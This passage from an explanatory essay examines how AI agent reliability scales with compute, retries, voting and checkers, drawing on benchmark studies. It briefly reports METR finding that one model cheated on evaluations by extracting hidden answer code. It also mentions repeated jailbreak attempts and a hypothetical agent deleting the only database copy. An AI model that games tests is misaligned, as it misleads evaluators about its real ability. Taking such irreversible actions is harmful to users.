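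Cheating is a newer problem. METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the result depended heavily on whether attempts to exploit the test were scored as successes or failures. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. A customer who wanted the work done properly would count such cheating as a failure.

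METR (2026) used five selected tasks to judge whether Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, could speed up AI research. Five tasks are too few to estimate a success rate, let alone a 99% horizon. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities of public models were getting harder to measure.

Results from real work may also differ from benchmark results. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal OpenAI data on research tasks to show that the length of task agents could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messy. METR agrees in part. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score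 substantially lower when someone judges the work as a whole. However, Naam's comparison covers only a few months, and the tasks people give an agent may get harder as it improves.

### Release dates are not amounts of compute

The Princeton study and METR both plot results against release dates. Between releases, developers changed the amount of compute, the training data, the training method and the tools, and models began to reason for longer before answering. As with NOAA's forecasts, the trend can't show how much compute contributed.

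Any rough estimate of the scaling exponent b depends heavily on how much of the improvement is attributed to compute. On METR's curve, each nine takes between 14 and 27 months. If compute grew fourfold a year and explained all of the improvement, the formula for years per nine gives a b of 0.7 to 1.4. If better algorithms also tripled the effect of that compute each year, b would be 0.4 to 0.8. It would be lower still if better data or tools contributed, or if compute for reinforcement learning grew faster. Each nine takes about 300 times the compute if b is 0.4, but only about 5 times if b is 1.4.

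A controlled comparison would train a series of models with the same design, data sources and training procedure but different amounts of compute. Varying compute by a factor of 1,000 would be informative, because failures would fall about 32-fold if b were 0.5 but only by half if b were 0.1. Researchers would have to vary compute for initial training, reinforcement learning and running the agent one at a time, because each can have a different effect.

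The tools, instructions and limits on running time would also have to stay fixed. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence about an AI system applies only to the configuration tested, and that a change to the model, a prompt or a tool requires new tests of whatever it affects. This is a safety rule for companies, but it also matters in an experiment on compute, because an improvement from a better browser introduced halfway through could be mistaken for a gain from scale.

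No such experiment on agents appears to have been published. The Princeton study compares smaller and larger models from the same companies, but those models can differ in much more than size. Sinha and colleagues came closer by comparing models of different sizes on one simple task, keeping a running total of numbers from a dictionary, but that task leaves out nearly everything that makes an agent's work difficult.

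The tests would also have to be much larger. METR's evaluation of a model takes about 1,000 runs, in which an agent with a 99.9% success rate would fail about once. The 26 usable tasks in τ-bench, at five runs each, give 130 runs. Even if an agent passed all 130 and the runs were independent, its failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, by the 3/n rule. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, repeating them adds no information, and a perfect record on 26 tasks would still allow a failure rate of up to 11%.

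## Retries, voting and checking: reliability bought at run time

Many of an agent's failures are chance slips that a second attempt would avoid, though retrying doesn't help with tasks it always fails. The strongest argument against exponentially rising compute is that, under the right conditions, the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts, so each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of inference compute as the last.

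### The same price for every nine

Suppose each attempt at a task fails with probability f, independently of the others, and a checker recognises every wrong result. The system then fails only if all k attempts fail:

failure = f^k

If f is 10%, one attempt gives 90% reliability, two give 99% and three give 99.9%, so each further nine takes one more attempt. An agent that fails half the time needs about 3.3 attempts per nine, and one that fails 90% of the time needs about 22. By comparison, going from 90% to 99.9% on a power law with b = 0.5 takes 10,000 times the compute.

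The average compute per task is even lower, because the system retries only after a failure. When f is 10%, it makes about 1.1 attempts per task, however many it is allowed.

Checks during a task save even more. The taxi described earlier, which makes 100 decisions per trip with 99% accuracy on each, completes 37% of its trips. If a checker could judge only whole trips, reaching 99% would take up to ten attempts per trip. If it could judge each decision and allow one retry, the failure rate per decision would drop to 0.01%, and the taxi would complete 99% of its trips with about 101 decisions per trip, including retries.

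Without a checker, a system can make several attempts and take the majority answer. Suppose again that attempts fail independently 10% of the time, and that all wrong answers are the same. Three votes go wrong when at least two do:

failure = 3f²(1 − f) + f³ = 2.8%

Five votes leave about 0.9% failures, and nine votes leave about 0.09%. Each tenfold cut in failures still takes a fixed number of extra votes, about four or five. But voting helps only if single attempts are right more often than not. If f is 60%, three votes raise the failure rate to 65%.

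### Up to 10,000 attempts at one problem

Real attempts don't behave like this. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had language models attempt the same mathematics and programming problems up to 10,000 times. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. This is the success rate a system would have with a perfect checker.

| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts |
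|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, repairs to real software (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 56% after 250 |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% after 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics (MATH) | 0.27% | 57% after 10,000 |

A weaker model with many attempts beat the best single-attempt system of the time, which solved 43% of the software problems. Retries could also save money, since five attempts by DeepSeek's model solved more of these problems than one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for about a fifth of the price.

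However, the last unsolved problems took a great many attempts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, left 17.1% of the MATH problems unsolved after 100 attempts and 1.6% after 10,000. That's roughly one nine for 100 times the compute, or an exponent of about 0.5. If every problem had been equally hard, the second hundred attempts would have cut failures as much as the first. (The 1.6% is just two problems out of 128, so the exponent is rough.)

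### How exponential curves add up to a power law

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* For each problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over all problems falls much more slowly because some problems have a tiny chance of success on each attempt.

Let p be the chance that one attempt solves a given problem, and suppose that near zero the density of problems is proportional to p^(β−1). A smaller β means more problems that are nearly impossible. After k attempts, a problem remains unsolved with probability (1 − p)^k, which is close to e^(−kp) when p is small. Averaging over the problems gives

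unsolved share ≈ ∫ c·p^(β−1)·e^(−kp) dp = c·Γ(β)·k^(−β)

where c is a constant and Γ, the gamma function, affects only the size of the constant in front. In other words, the problems left after k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k, and their share of the total is proportional to (1/k)^β. The exponent β plays the part of b, so each nine takes 10^(1/β) times as many attempts.

The table compares three sets of problems. In all of them, a single attempt succeeds half the time on average.

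| Unsolved share | Every problem has p = 50% | p spread evenly from 0 to 1 (β = 1) | p mostly near 0 or 1 (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 attempts | 9 | 32 |
| 1% | 7 | 99 | about 3,200 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 999 | about 320,000 |

All three sets would score the same on a test of single attempts, but the last needs 32,000 times as many attempts as the first to reach 99.9%.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if the problems have such a tail. They tested this explanation on Brown and colleagues' mathematics data and on repeated attempts to jailbreak models (trick them into answering harmful requests). Llama 3 8B was an exception to the power law because attackers eventually succeeded with every prompt. There was no tail of nearly impossible prompts, so the share it resisted fell faster.

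The jailbreaks also show that retries can reduce reliability, because an attacker needs only one success. A model that resists 99.9% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 tries.

The shape of the tail is hard to measure. If a model fails a problem 100 times, its true chance of success might be one in 1,000 or zero, and more attempts would help only in the first case. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that testing a fixed number of attempts per problem can't determine the success rate with far more attempts, even with unlimited problems. Forecasts therefore depend partly on the curve researchers assume. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends spending most test attempts on the hardest problems, since easy ones provide almost no information about the tail.

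### Systematic failures and shared mistakes

When p is exactly zero for some inputs, retries can't reduce the failure rate below the share of those inputs. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time overall, always failing on one input in 100 and failing by chance on the rest. With a perfect checker, the failure rate is 1.8% after two attempts and 1.07% after three, and it never falls below 1%. The most accurate agent in Rabanser and colleagues' study failed 20% of the time, mostly on the same tasks in every run, so even unlimited retries might leave a failure rate of about 15%.

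Voting has a higher minimum failure rate because it fails on every input where the most common answer is wrong, even if the right answer comes up often. On the MATH problems, 100 times as many attempts raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage by more than 15 points. When the answer was chosen by majority vote or by a reward model, a network trained to score answers, the extra attempts raised the success rate by at most a point, from 40.5% to 41.4%.

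*Model Capability Dominates* gives a formula for how much N votes are worth when their errors have an average correlation ρ:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.3, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that eight votes count as 2.6. An unlimited number would count as only 3.3.

Asking different models doesn't remove the correlation between errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more often among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

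Longer reasoning can also make agreement between answers less informative. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, turned reasoning on and off in the same models and compared their wrong answers. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. A user who sees five identical answers from a reasoning model therefore has less reason to be confident than the voting formula implies.

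### Wrong answers that pass the check

An imperfect checker leaves another floor. Suppose it accepts a right answer with probability r and a wrong one with probability w, and the system submits the first answer it accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the success rate after N attempts as

success = (p·r/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = p·r + (1 − p)·w

More attempts make the second factor approach 1, but success can never exceed p·r/s, the share of accepted answers that are right.

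If p is 90% and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, retrying can't bring the failure rate below about 0.55%. Cutting that rate tenfold takes a checker that accepts only 0.5% of wrong answers. On a harder problem where p is 10%, the first checker can't bring the failure rate below 31%.

This explains why the best number of attempts can be small even if compute is free. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) checked programs with the ordinary tests from two programming benchmarks, then used a much more thorough set of tests to determine which programs were correct. Models solved easy problems in the first few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard ones, where wrong programs were more likely to pass the ordinary tests. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit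 was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown. If mistakes did enough harm, it was best to make no attempts.

Some weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of their programs that passed the tests were wrong. GPT-4o makes fewer mistakes, but the tests miss a larger share of them. Iyengar found that the tests accepted 31% of wrong programs from GPT-4o, compared with about 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, an early small model. If GPT-4o were right 90% of the time on each problem, retries still couldn't bring its failure rate below about 3.3%.

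Language models used as judges also miss some of the same errors. On one set of mathematics problems, about a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges, and using nine judgements instead of one barely changed the final success rate. On difficult science questions, where the judges' errors varied more, using nine judgements raised the success rate by as much as 4.8 points.

Rejecting good answers usually does less harm, since the system can try again. But it can do serious harm when the system gets only one attempt. A checker that read software repairs lowered an agent's success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% by rejecting correct ones.

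### Finding the last few failures

If voting removes chance errors, the failures that remain should cluster on particular inputs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested this at much higher reliability than most studies of language models. They turned nine school arithmetic problems into templates with changeable names and numbers and generated about 100,000 versions of each. Three small models answered them, with majority votes over up to 24 attempts.

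The failures clustered on particular values in the problems, and adding more votes concentrated them further. When gpt-oss-20b had to work out how many of a juggler's balls were blue, about 82% of its failures came from versions with the fraction 2/7. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite often failed to multiply 35 by 43. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct went wrong when a recipe contained one cup of water, because it needlessly converted the cup into 16 teaspoons.

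Because failures cluster this way, rare ones can be measured with fewer test runs. Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes roughly ten million ordinary runs. Kim and colleagues used a search to learn which names and numbers cause failures, tested those more often, and reweighted the results, as driving researchers do with simulated crashes. This cut the number of runs needed for the same precision by a factor of up to 156.

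The factor of 156 is exceptional. It comes from Gemini on one template, with votes over 16 attempts. With four attempts, the saving on the same template was only 6%. Most savings were by a factor of between 2 and 17. There was almost no saving on a template where Gemini still failed 2.6% of the time, because its failures were too spread out.

The method reduces the compute needed to measure reliability, but it doesn't make the models more reliable. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen 0.061%, a difference that an ordinary benchmark would miss. Some combinations of model and template produced no failures in a million test draws, which is consistent with 99.999% reliability ("five nines"), but only for one narrow kind of sum.

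Knowing which inputs cause failures can also reduce the compute needed to fix them. Kim and colleagues suggest training on those inputs or adding safeguards for them. A calculator would prevent most of Gemini's mistakes on 35 × 43 with a tiny fraction of the compute a larger model would need. Such targeted fixes work less well when nobody can list the inputs in advance, as with rare events on the road.

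### More reasoning or more training

A model can also use inference compute to reason longer in a single attempt. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord concludes that matching the gain from 10 times the inference compute takes 100 times the reinforcement-learning compute.

Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against inference compute and reinforcement-learning compute. With 100 times the inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times the reinforcement-learning compute, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the training compute. A later chart is consistent with this, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000 times. Ord notes that o3, which had about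 ten times as much reinforcement-learning training as o1, matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that this evidence is thin because it comes from a few points on charts with missing numbers. Ord's preprint includes a version with relative compute marked, which answers part of the objection. Epoch AI also cites a study in which a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope. Doubling it would close the gap, but the study used far less compute than o1 or o3. Ord's data also end with GPT-5, released in August 2025.

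A company also pays for longer reasoning every time the model is used, but for training only once. Epoch AI replies that the price of a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year, so the expense may not last. It adds that this trend may partly reflect small models that do well on benchmarks but are more brittle, which would matter a lot for reliability.

The AIME charts give a rough estimate of the compute needed for each extra nine of reliability. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of success by 16. If the scores follow the same S-shaped curve as Elo ratings, with no floor on the error rate, each nine near the top takes about 46 times the inference compute or 2,100 times the reinforcement-learning compute. These figures extend the curves well beyond the measured scores, but they suggest that longer reasoning takes much more compute per nine than ideal retries.

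If an input always fails, however, retries can't help, and only a change to the system, such as more training or a new tool, can raise p above zero. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning has let models perform tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute.

### Tasks that allow a check and a second try

Few tasks have a nearly perfect checker. The best example is formal mathematics, where a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that verifies every step, accepts only valid proofs. Even there, someone must first state the problem correctly in formal language. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) also lists code with a test suite and numerical answers with an answer key, but points out that most tasks have no dependable checker. Someone asking for legal advice, for example, has no answer key to check the response against.

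Software is the most important case where checking is possible but imperfect. Tests take little compute to run, and developers can reject a bad repair before anyone uses it. But Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different results for the same program. Retries also don't help when no model can find a solution. Iyengar counted 26 problems, out of 500 in a related benchmark, that none of 175 submitted systems had solved, though some of those problems may have faulty tests.

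Retrying also works only if the first attempt did no lasting harm. A programmer can discard a failed repair, but a taxi can't undo a collision, and an agent that deletes the only copy of a database can't start again. Sometimes there is also no time to retry, as when a car has a fraction of a second to react.

Systems can partly avoid this by checking plans before they act. An agent can work on a copy of the database, and a driving model can compare many possible paths before it follows one. The check has to predict the consequences of an action instead of observing them, so it will miss some bad plans. If 10% of an agent's plans are bad and the check misses 5% of those, about one in 180 of the actions it takes will still go wrong, and no later attempt can undo it.
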